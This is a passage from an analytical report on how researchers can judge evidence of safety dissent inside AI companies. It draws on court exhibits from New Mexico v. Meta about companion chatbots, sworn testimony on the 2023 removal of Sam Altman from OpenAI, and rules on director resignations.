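xAI had also asked the court to add Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, to the people whose files OpenAI had to search. Alignment is research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, so Leike's files would interest anyone studying safety dissent. The court refused because he had not worked on the Apple deal at the centre of the lawsuit and his documents seemed barely relevant, if at all. The absence of his files from that case therefore says nothing about whether he objected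 to any of OpenAI's decisions, and OpenAI did not conceal them by leaving them out.

Keeping dissent private protects objectors as well as companies. A complaint about a rushed test may name the colleague who ran it, and an employee who spoke to an investigator in confidence may not want her words in print. There is also some evidence that people speak less candidly when they know their discussions will be published. After officials at the US Federal Reserve learned that theirs would become public, they asked fewer questions and relied more on prepared remarks. If an AI developer published every safety meeting, the record might be more complete, but employees might be less honest in the meetings.

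These are better reasons for restricting who reads a document than for never writing it. A company can record an objection in full, show the record to directors and withhold it from everyone else. For compliance reviews, Homewood and colleagues suggest giving the board a detailed report and letting employees read a lightly redacted one under a confidentiality agreement. The main arguments for writing nothing down are that people speak more candidly when they aren't being recorded and that records could leak or be used in lawsuits.

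A missing document is not by itself evidence of concealment. As with the missing meeting notes in the earlier example, it matters whether the gap departs from the company's usual practice. For deleted chats, a researcher can ask whether the deletion rule predated the dispute, whether it applied to both routine and sensitive topics, and whether the company suspended it once a lawsuit was likely. Google did not suspend its rule, which is why Donato could infer its intent without having read the missing messages.

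## What do company files released in court add?

A lawsuit can reveal a company's internal messages, but lawyers choose which ones the public sees based on what will help them win the case.

### From a request to an exhibit

In discovery, one side asks for documents on a topic. The other side's lawyers search the files of certain employees, hold back anything privileged and hand over the rest. Most of that material usually stays confidential. The public sees a document only if a lawyer attaches it to a filing or shows it at trial, and even then the court may seal it or allow redactions.

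A company's record-keeping determines which files can be found, and a litigant then chooses as exhibits the ones that help its argument. A lawyer trying to prove that managers ignored warnings will file the warnings, but has little reason to file messages in which staff called the product safe.

New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in December 2023 over harm to children on the company's platforms. The state's early court papers had passages blacked out. Ortutay (2024) reported on newly unredacted documents released six weeks after the lawsuit began, in *Meta’s ‘historical reluctance’ to protect children on Instagram laid bare*.

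Meta released its AI companion chatbots in early 2024, after the state had sued, and resisted handing over records about them. Its lawyers called the records irrelevant, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. In October 2025 Meta told the court that the request was "entirely infeasible" with two months of fact discovery left. The state won the dispute at a hearing on 7 November, but Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) said it was not yet clear which records Meta would have to produce. The trial began on 2 February 2026, which left little time to search.

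New Mexico was already choosing its evidence that November, when it filed half a dozen motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide claims without a trial. Swift (2025), in *Meta hit with New Mexico summary judgment motion over kids' safety*, said the motions presented the state's evidence that Meta knowingly put children at risk to increase profits.

Judges also select which documents to cite. In the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid cited little more than a dozen of the state's exhibits, whose numbers run as high as 7976. He quoted only a handful of internal Meta documents, and none of those quotations was about chatbots.

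### Who objected to Meta's companions

On 26 January 2026, a state filing became public that quoted Meta employees' messages about the company's AI companions, characters that users can talk to as friends or romantic partners. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described the filing in an article that DZRH News reprinted as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, said he did not think that "creating and marketing a product that creates U18 [under-18] romantic AI's for adults" was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global safety head, agreed that safety staff should push to stop adults from creating romantic characters under 18, because "it sexualizes minors".

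Other employees wanted parents to be able to switch the chatbots off. In March 2024 one of them, whom Reuters did not name, wrote to a colleague that "we" had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off". In the same exchange, employees mentioned work on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise. In an email, he worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use for them, asked "Is that really what we want these products to be known for"? and predicted a backlash from society. Clegg's quoted words are at least as much about Meta's reputation as about harm to teenagers, so they are harder to classify as safety dissent than Sinha's or Davis's. The rest of the email might settle the question. None of the three responded to Reuters's requests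 for comment.

The evidence about who decided otherwise is weaker, because the documents cited in the filing include nothing written by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Other people described his views:

- In a February 2024 message, an employee whose name is redacted relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least younger teens. He also reportedly thought adults should not be able to use under-18 characters for romance.
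- According to a summary of a meeting dated 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to "allow adults to engage in racier conversation on topics like sex".
- The employee who wrote about parental controls in March added that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision".

The state argued that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had "rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff". That description combines disputes that may have had different outcomes. According to the February message, Zuckerberg agreed with the objection that Sinha and Davis put in writing. He reportedly refused a request for parental controls, but the people quoted as making it are anonymous.

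| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and Davis objected to under-18 romantic characters for adults | Their own messages | Documented |
| Staff asked for parental controls, and the leaders of Meta's generative AI group resisted | A message from an employee who described the effort as "we" | Documented |
| Zuckerberg rejected parental controls | The March exchange, which reports what those leaders said | Alleged |
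| Zuckerberg wanted looser rules than staff had proposed | The meeting summary | Alleged, or documented if its writer heard him say so |
| Zuckerberg opposed under-18 romantic characters for adults | The redacted employee's message | Alleged |
| Zuckerberg overruled Sinha and Davis on those characters | No direct evidence, and the February message points the other way | Unknown |

The February message doesn't show that Meta did what Zuckerberg reportedly wanted. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included overtly sexualised underage characters. The employee may have misreported Zuckerberg's view, other staff may have disregarded it, or the safeguards may have failed.

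### How Meta reads the documents

Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents". He told Reuters that even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create romantic characters under 18. In posts reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026), Stone said the February message contradicted the headline that Zuckerberg had "blocked curbs".

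Stone is right that the headline is broader than the evidence. But the replies that Reuters and Daring Fireball quoted don't address parental controls. They also concern "explicit" conversations, which may not include romantic ones. In August 2025 Reuters had reported that Meta's guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said this permission had been an error. Zuckerberg could therefore have opposed explicit chats with teenagers while the company allowed romantic ones. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* follows the documents more closely, reporting both his opposition to explicit chats with minors and his alleged refusal of the controls.

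These articles shouldn't count as independent confirmation of one another. Engadget relied on Reuters for the parental controls message, and Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) is the Reuters text under another headline.

A friend of Daring Fireball's author, with long experience at a large company, pointed out that a manager's claim about what the chief executive said is not the same as the chief executive saying it. The leaders of the AI group had a reason to cite Zuckerberg, since his name would probably end the argument. Suppose they would cite him 90% of the time if he had made the decision and 30% if he had not. These invented figures give a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise a 50% probability that he decided to 75%. The message is much better evidence of why the staff gave up. They may have done so because they believed the decision was his,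 whether or not it was.

The filing cites nothing written by Zuckerberg. The state would very probably have quoted a message in which he refused parental controls, so it probably didn't have one by January 2026. The lack of a quoted message is weaker evidence that he never refused them, because the state had won access to chatbot records less than three months earlier and a chief executive can make such a decision without writing it down.

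The trial didn't establish who had rejected the safety staff's advice. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of a consumer protection law and set a penalty of $375 million. In August Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million towards repairing the harm. His finding about chatbots relied on an outside expert, Brian Levine, who testified about how people could misuse them. Biedscheid made no finding about the argument between employees, which he didn't need to resolve to decide whether Meta's platforms harmed the public.

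Biedscheid ordered Meta to stop adults in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised chatbot conversations that simulate a minor, which is close to what Sinha and Davis wanted in 2024. The order doesn't show how Meta's executives responded to Sinha and Davis. The plaintiff's summary of the case, the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), doesn't mention chatbots. Someone who read only that summary and the judgment would not learn that anyone at Meta had raised objections about the chatbots.

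### Lawyers and the writing of research

Lawyers may also influence what researchers write down. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about the company's research on children in virtual reality. The employees alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked this research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. One of the group, the former researcher Jason Sattizahn, testified to a Senate subcommittee that month. New Mexico also sought his testimony, but according to Briefly, Meta would not consent to the subpoena.

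Meta denied suppressing research. It said the allegations relied on a few examples chosen to fit a false story, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues connected with its virtual reality division, including youth safety. That number is evidence that research took place, but it doesn't show whether lawyers changed the questions or the wording of the findings.

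In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled in a separate case that privilege did not protect some communications in which Meta's lawyers advised researchers about their work on harm to teenagers. The judge applied an exception for legal advice used to further a crime or fraud. Meta described the conversations as routine and said nobody had deleted any findings.

Hughes (2026), in *Meta ordered by New Mexico to issue internal document in addiction case*, reported that Biedscheid had also ordered Meta to hand over a previously privileged document a week after the trial began. According to unredacted documents described in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, Meta had rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health. Any study that was not carried out as a result left no findings to recover.

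The allegations mainly concern social media and virtual reality, so they don't show that lawyers influenced the messages about companion chatbots. They do give researchers a reason to ask for drafts, study proposals and lawyers' comments as well as final reports. If a draft describes a danger that the final version leaves out, the change is evidence of filtering, but researchers would still need to know who made it and why.

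The tobacco industry provides an older and better-documented example. In 1995 Stanton Glantz and colleagues published studies of leaked files from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. They found that its lawyers had helped control scientific research to protect the company from lawsuits. In a 1985 memo, one company lawyer proposed removing scientific documents as "deadwood" and advised staff not to make notes about it.

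### Counting documents by a rule

Legal settlements in 1998 required cigarette companies to publish documents they had produced in lawsuits, which gave tobacco researchers far more than a few leaked or filed papers. An archive at the University of California, San Francisco, now holds more than 14 million documents. Historians can search them directly, including those that neither side used in court. The archive still lacks documents that the companies destroyed or successfully withheld.

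The historians of science Supran and Oreskes (2017) used a more systematic method in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. In 2015 ExxonMobil had accused journalists of cherry-picking its files and invited the public to read all the documents. Supran and Oreskes analysed 187: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements written like newspaper editorials. They coded each document's position on whether climate change was real, caused by humans, serious and solvable.

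A study of ExxonMobil's climate communications found that 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. The study concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public.

ExxonMobil rejected the study. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, and ExxonMobil said the study had compared one firm's research with the other's advertisements. In a later addendum, Supran and Oreskes analysed more advertisements, considered the companies separately and reported that each had misled the public. The choice of leaked files matters less to their result because the peer-reviewed papers were already public and differed from the advertorials just as much as the leaked files did.

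Staff at AI developers rarely publish their objections to a release, so a study of dissent there could not rely on published papers in the same way. It would depend much more on which internal documents the researchers could see. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 messages about a release (5%) contain an objection. The plaintiff files 40 messages, including 30 objections, and the company files another 40, including two objections. These 80 exhibits would prove that people had objected, but someone who coded them all would find a rate of 40%, eight times too high.

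To measure how common objections were, researchers would need every message about the release from a fixed list of people over a fixed period, or a random sample of those messages. A court or a company could let them read the files in confidence and publish only the counts. They would also have to define an objection before reading. In Meta's case, the definition would have to separate objections about under-18 characters for adults, romantic chats with teenagers, and parental controls, and distinguish a person's own opinion from a colleague's report of it.

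Two people could then code each message without knowing which side had filed it, and report how often they agreed. Comparing the results with the system card or public safety policy for the same product would show which concerns the company had disclosed. If researchers have only court exhibits, such as those from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, they can at least record which side filed each one. An objection that appears in the company's own exhibits is less likely to seem prominent just because the plaintiff's lawyers chose to highlight it.

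## Who wanted Sam Altman removed in 2023, and was safety the reason?

Four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner have since given their reasons under oath, and all three described distrust of Altman rather than a wish to stop a particular model. Outsiders did not learn this for two and a half years, and many of them believed a more dramatic story in the meantime.

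### The statement and the Q* rumour

OpenAI (2023) announced on 17 November that its board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications" with directors, which hindered their oversight of the company. The board gave no example. It repeated OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all humanity but did not accuse Altman of endangering anyone. O'Brien (2023), writing for the Associated Press the next day, relied on the board's own phrases to explain its decision.

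The directors told people inside the company little more. Emmett Shear, the second of two interim chief executives that week, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. In Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, people close to the board said it had acted as soon as it had a majority because it expected Altman to fight back if he heard of the plan. That explains why the directors acted quickly, but not why they said so little afterwards.

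Reuters then reported what appeared to be the missing reason for the dismissal. In a story that TechCentral reprinted on 23 November, it said several researchers had sent the board a letter before the dismissal, warning that a discovery could threaten humanity. Reuters linked the letter to Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a project whose model could solve school-level maths problems. Some people at OpenAI thought Q* might be a breakthrough towards AGI, which the company defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks.

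Reuters relied on two anonymous sources and said its reporters had not seen the letter, which the sources called one factor in a longer list of grievances. One source also said that an internal message to staff had acknowledged both Q* and the letter. An OpenAI spokesperson said the message only alerted staff to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged Q* in an internal email, which readers could easily take to mean that the company had confirmed the report.

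Within days, Platformer and The Messenger both reported that the board had never received such a letter. AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) summarised the Messenger report, which cited two people familiar with the board's thinking who also doubted that anyone had written one. The two outlets may have spoken to the same people, so these denials may amount to one. They are still fairly persuasive, because the directors were under pressure to justify themselves and a warning from researchers would have helped them do so.

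Q* was a real project. Two people familiar with it told The Atlantic that OpenAI was working on it, though they doubted it was a breakthrough anyone should fear. The letter is best graded as alleged. The claim that it caused Altman's dismissal has almost no support left, since the three directors gave other reasons when lawyers questioned them.

A second, anonymous letter circulated that week, in which supposed OpenAI staff accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of "deceit and manipulation". Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, posted a link to it. According to Platformer, the board never received that letter either. Its accusations are much closer than the Q* story to what the directors later said under oath, but that doesn't show who wrote it.

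Toner gave the first explanation from a named director when she resigned from the board at the end of November. She wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a wish to slow down OpenAI's work. Critics were accusing the directors of wanting to slow it down, so she had a reason to deny this whether or not it was true.

### Interviews and books

Toner went further in May 2024, saying on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied. As one example, she said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said two executives, whom she did not name, had brought the board screenshots and other evidence in October 2023.

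In Toner's account, safety was one of the subjects on which Altman had misled the board. Before she gave that account, most people who thought safety had caused the dismissal imagined a dispute about a dangerous product.

Two books published in May 2025, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, identify the executives as Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board appointed as the first interim chief executive. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives a similar account, in which Murati, Sutskever and Toner began to document Altman's actions. It adds that directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund.

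By June 2025, a well-informed reader could have learned from Fortune (2025) that early reports attributed the dismissal to Altman's leadership and his communication with the board, "particularly regarding AI safety", and that later reports described doubts among senior executives. Fortune cited an article in which Hao reported that Murati had told staff she was not comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI.

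A lawyer later questioned Sutskever under oath about two sentences in a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey. Sutskever confirmed the first, which said he had been waiting for a board that would be willing to replace Altman. The second said he had expected employees to cheer, but he testified that he had expected no strong feelings either way. He also said he had not spoken to Hagey, so she had learned about both points from other people, and was right on the first and close on the second.

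### Sutskever's memos

Sutskever gave this evidence in a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025, as part of a lawsuit Musk had filed in 2024 alleging that OpenAI and Altman had abandoned the company's charitable purpose. Musk's lawyers asked about a memo that Sutskever had sent to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner before the vote. On its first page, Sutskever had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He testified that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action.

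The deposition showed that Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He had looked like a reluctant participant in 2023 because, days after the dismissal, he publicly regretted his part in it and voted to bring Altman back. According to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, he changed course because he feared that the company would collapse. His reversal therefore isn't evidence that he had come to think Altman honest.

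Sutskever wrote the memo to support an accusation he had already made to the independent directors. He testified that he had already discussed Altman's conduct with them when one, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He didn't send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Altman therefore had no chance to answer, and the memo contains only one side of each dispute.

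Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, including her written review of Altman and texts between Altman and Brockman. Screenshots show what people wrote at the time, so they have some value even if the person who supplied them is biased. But the memo also contained stories that no screenshots supported. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who said she had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and Altman maintains that Y Combinator did not fire him.

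The second-hand sourcing matters most for the part of the memo about safety. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that reviewed models before release. Under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati, the memo discussed what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about sending GPT-4 Turbo to that board. Sutskever said at his deposition that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported the review, but later realised he had only heard about it from others. He had not spoken to Kwon. He now considered second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

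Toner later testified that two members of Altman's inner management team had brought complaints to the board. If these were Murati and Sutskever, as the books say, their complaints were far from independent, because Murati had supplied most of Sutskever's examples. Sutskever also wrote that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would run. That is first-hand evidence, though from someone with a personal grievance.

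Sutskever sent the memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also wrote a memo about Brockman and testified that his lawyers had a copy of it. Musk's lawyers complained that they had not received the Brockman memo, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that they had never asked for it. Partly because of this disagreement, there is a court exhibit for the Altman memo but not for the Brockman memo, so we can't infer from the exhibits which memo mattered more to the directors.

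Accounts of the memo's length differ. A lawyer at the deposition called it a 52-page memo, and Sutskever agreed. The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026 described about 70 pages of material. According to Tech Brew, one of the memos the magazine obtained begins with a list headed "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of", with "Lying" as the first item. The court exhibit opens with the same words. Its page numbers are consistent with 52 pages, because lawyers identified page 529 as its second page and cited pages as late as 570, so it has at least 43 pages.

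The New Yorker therefore almost certainly had the same memo, or a version of it, along with something else. The reason for the difference in length is unknown. The extra pages could be the Brockman memo, or supporting material that Sutskever gathered but left out of the version he sent.

### The New Yorker and the trial

For the New Yorker, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed Altman and more than a hundred other people, and drew on notes by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI in 2020. On WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that many small episodes together persuaded people such as Sutskever that Altman couldn't be entrusted with the technology. He said there was no single conclusive piece of evidence, although people in Silicon Valley had been asking since 2023 what Sutskever had seen, as if he had discovered one terrible secret.

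Many small episodes are convincing only if they come from different people. Farrow said a majority of the people they interviewed had found they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. This is broader evidence than the memo, although many of these people had worked together and may have influenced one another. Farrow leaned towards a milder reading, in which Altman wants to please people and tells each group what it wants to hear.

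Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Before the trial, TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* reported that the court had unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of the main depositions. Evidence from five people bears most directly on Altman's dismissal.

| Person | Position in November 2023 | Contemporaneous evidence | Later testimony | Interest when speaking |
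|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and director; voted for removal | His memo; his public regret after the dismissal | He wanted Altman dismissed for lying and for undermining executives | Held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion; ran a rival AI company |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer, then interim chief executive; no vote | Her screenshots in the memo; her efforts to bring Altman back | Altman deceived her at times, but she wanted him to stay | Ran a rival AI company |
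| Helen Toner | Independent director; voted for removal | The board's statement; her message on resigning | Altman lacked candour, resisted oversight and manipulated the board's processes | Defending her own vote |
| Tasha McCauley | Independent director; voted for removal | The board's statement | Altman lied and resisted oversight, and others copied his dishonesty | Defending her own vote |
| Shivon Zilis | Former director, who had left earlier that year; no vote | None reported | The board was alarmed that it had no notice of ChatGPT's release | Worked for Musk's company Neuralink; mother of four of his children |

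Sutskever criticized Altman even though a victory for Musk could have damaged OpenAI, his largest financial interest. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers. Zilis's interests were aligned with Musk's, so her testimony needs more corroboration.

Republic World, using a Reuters report, said Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. In his deposition, he had said only that he had *considered* Altman's removal for at least a year and had collected the screenshots after the directors asked. The two accounts suggest he spent different lengths of time building a case. The deposition is the better source because its transcript gives the questions and his exact answers.

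Murati's position is the hardest to establish. She supplied most of the evidence for removing Altman, and in recorded testimony described in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she said he had told people opposite things, set executives against one another and undermined her. But she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

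This isn't necessarily a contradiction. Murati may have complained to the board because she wanted it to restrain Altman, without knowing what it planned to do with her screenshots. Sutskever testified that he had discussed Altman's removal with her, but that doesn't show she supported it. Or she may have accepted the dismissal at first and turned against it when the company began to fall apart. She said OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk" of doing so.

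Murati's role as a source for the memo is corroborated, but her opinion before the vote about removing Altman is unknown. Fortune (2026) reports that when Altman asked her by text that week whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." She could have written that whether she had always opposed the dismissal or regretted helping to bring it about.

News reports of the trial also need checking against one another. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) said Murati recalled *Musk* "creating chaos" among top executives. Khaleej Times reported that she was describing Altman, which fits the rest of her testimony, so Bloomberg Government probably confused the names.

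Toner and McCauley gave overlapping reasons for removing Altman but emphasised different ones. In testimony quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, Toner listed his lack of honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, the two executives' complaints and his manipulation of board processes. She focused on whether the board could do its job.

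McCauley spoke more about the effect on the company. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she described "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behaviour and a culture in which others copied his dishonesty. Atkins (2026) reports the same concern in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. McCauley also said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, so she and Toner agreed on the central point.

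TechCentral carried the news of Musk's defeat in the case on 18 May 2026.

### What Altman and OpenAI answered

Altman rejected the general charge of dishonesty in court. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quoted him as saying he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Musk's lawyer asked whether people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Government, that he had heard people say that. Neither answer addresses particular episodes, such as what he told Murati about the safety review.

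Altman was more reflective with the New Yorker. Farrow said Altman acknowledged having had some problems with telling people what they wanted to hear, attributed them to a wish to please, and talked about having changed. This is a partial admission about his management style, but it doesn't amount to admitting that he lied to the board.

OpenAI's reply came mainly from Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the directors who had overseen the WilmerHale review. In a letter to The Economist in May 2024, they rejected Toner's and McCauley's account and cited the review's finding on safety. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This reasonably answers the charge that the release was reckless, but not the complaint that nobody told the board.

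### Safety, honesty or management?

In their reported testimony, the directors do not describe asking OpenAI to delay or withdraw a product, which they probably would have done if they had acted to stop a dangerous one. Their choice of Murati as interim chief executive is also slight evidence against that motive, because she had led the development of ChatGPT and ran the company's research and product work as well as safety.

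Musk's lawyers had a strong reason to look for a safety motive. He presented himself at the trial as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, so a director who had voted to stop a dangerous model would have been an ideal witness. If safety had been the main motive, it would very probably have come up in the testimony, so its absence is fairly strong evidence that safety was not the main motive. The absence of a stated safety motive in November 2023 meant little because the board was saying almost nothing.

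Safety was nevertheless the subject of several episodes that made directors or executives distrust Altman. The best documented is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication to the board. Toner testified that she first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. On the podcast in 2024, she had said the directors learned of it on Twitter. These accounts differ on how the news arrived, but in all of them the board had no warning. Zilis and Toner had different interests when they spoke, so their agreement corroborates the lack of notice. That complaint is more about oversight than about the model's dangers.

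The deployment of GPT-4 in India is more closely connected to safety. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of the model on Bing users in India without prior approval from the joint safety board. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, described the tests to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It later admitted that they had used a forerunner of GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

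According to Hagey's reporting, independent directors learned of the India tests only when an employee stopped a director after a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned them. Microsoft's admission corroborates the tests, but this account of the meeting is best graded as alleged. Because Microsoft ran the tests, the directors' grievance against Altman would have been that he didn't tell them about a missed safety review. The board dismissed him about a year later, and Toner did not include India among the reasons she gave in her reported testimony. The episode may have added to the directors' distrust, but there is little evidence that it directly affected the vote.

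Murati's dispute about the safety review fits all three motives. According to Futurism, she testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. AIChief reports that she checked with Kwon and found that his account did not match Altman's. A safety researcher might call this an attempt to avoid a safety check. Sutskever put the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, which appears to be the same episode, under "lying". Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and said she had wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her work.

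Murati's complaint therefore doesn't count as safety dissent, even though it concerned a safety review, and neither does most of Sutskever's memo. But Sutskever did connect Altman's character with risk, testifying at the trial that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors drew a similar conclusion from the documents, because they believed Altman's job gave him responsibility for humanity's future. Safety was a reason dishonesty mattered so much to these people, whereas a director of an ordinary software company might have tolerated the same behaviour.

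Concern about Altman's honesty with the board is the best-supported motive for his removal. The directors gave this reason on the day they dismissed him, before Musk sued, so Musk's lawyers can't have created it by selecting evidence. McCauley, Sutskever and Toner later repeated it under oath. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent accounts would be, because they had made the decision together and agreed on a public statement. The trial may also have made honesty seem more important than it was, since Musk's lawyers used the former directors' testimony to attack Altman's credibility as a witness.

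There is also good evidence that poor management was a motive. The directors heard this complaint mainly from executives who worked for Altman, and it strengthened a distrust that some directors already felt. Distrust and poor management overlap as motives, because telling two executives opposite things is both dishonest and bad management.

OpenAI's lawyer explored a different explanation when she questioned Sutskever. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. After Altman's dismissal, the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the most supportive, though he did not know which side had proposed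 the merger. Toner may have had a personal reason to act against Altman, and she may have preferred Anthropic's approach. But the merger talks began after the vote and ended very quickly, so they are weak evidence of a prior plan.

Sutskever testified that he had not thought removing Altman was feasible until several directors left for unrelated reasons and Altman's allies no longer had a clear majority. Three people had stepped down earlier in 2023, and the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. When Murati's and Sutskever's complaints reached the independent directors that autumn, four votes were enough to remove Altman. These changes to the board offer a reason for the November timing, which the Q* story had seemed to explain better than the other accounts because it involved a sudden discovery.

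## What do resignations and dismissals reveal?

Ilya Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner eventually explained under oath why they had dismissed Sam Altman, but most people who leave an AI developer never testify. Outsiders know roughly when they left and whatever reason they or the company chose to give. Both usually have something to gain or lose by what they say.

### When directors have to give a reason

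If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, US securities rules give the company four business days to disclose it under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting important events to investors. The company must describe the disagreement and file anything the director wrote about it, and the director can publish a reply.

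For other resignations, the company doesn't have to give a reason. A director who has argued with the chief executive for a year can therefore leave behind a detailed public record or almost none, depending on whether the company accepts that she resigned because of the argument. Companies can also influence the wording of resignation letters. Advice to company lawyers in 2005 included training directors to write letters that gave a reason and said there had been no disagreement.

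In *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, Huang, Segal and colleagues examined whether the reasons independent directors give for resigning are informative and credible. Directors see private information about the company, so they may leave when they expect it to do badly, before its results can damage their reputations. But they may hide this motive if they own shares in the company, do business with it or want seats on other boards. The findings were consistent with directors leaving for this reason and with their hiding it.

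Companies can be just as discreet about disagreements. *The Sound of Silence* (2024), a legal study of directors' resignations, includes several cases in which a company's disclosures omitted a disagreement with a departing director or officer despite strong evidence of one. When directors did leave in protest, the conflict was already public. This limits how much an outspoken resignation can alert investors to misconduct they can't see for themselves, a benefit described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (2024).

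As with other denials, a statement that there was no disagreement is therefore weak evidence, while an admitted disagreement is much stronger.

None of the AI staff discussed below left as a director of a listed company, so Item 5.02 did not require anyone to explain their departure. They had similar reasons to keep quiet, including equity, exit contracts and the hope of working again in a small industry.

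### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

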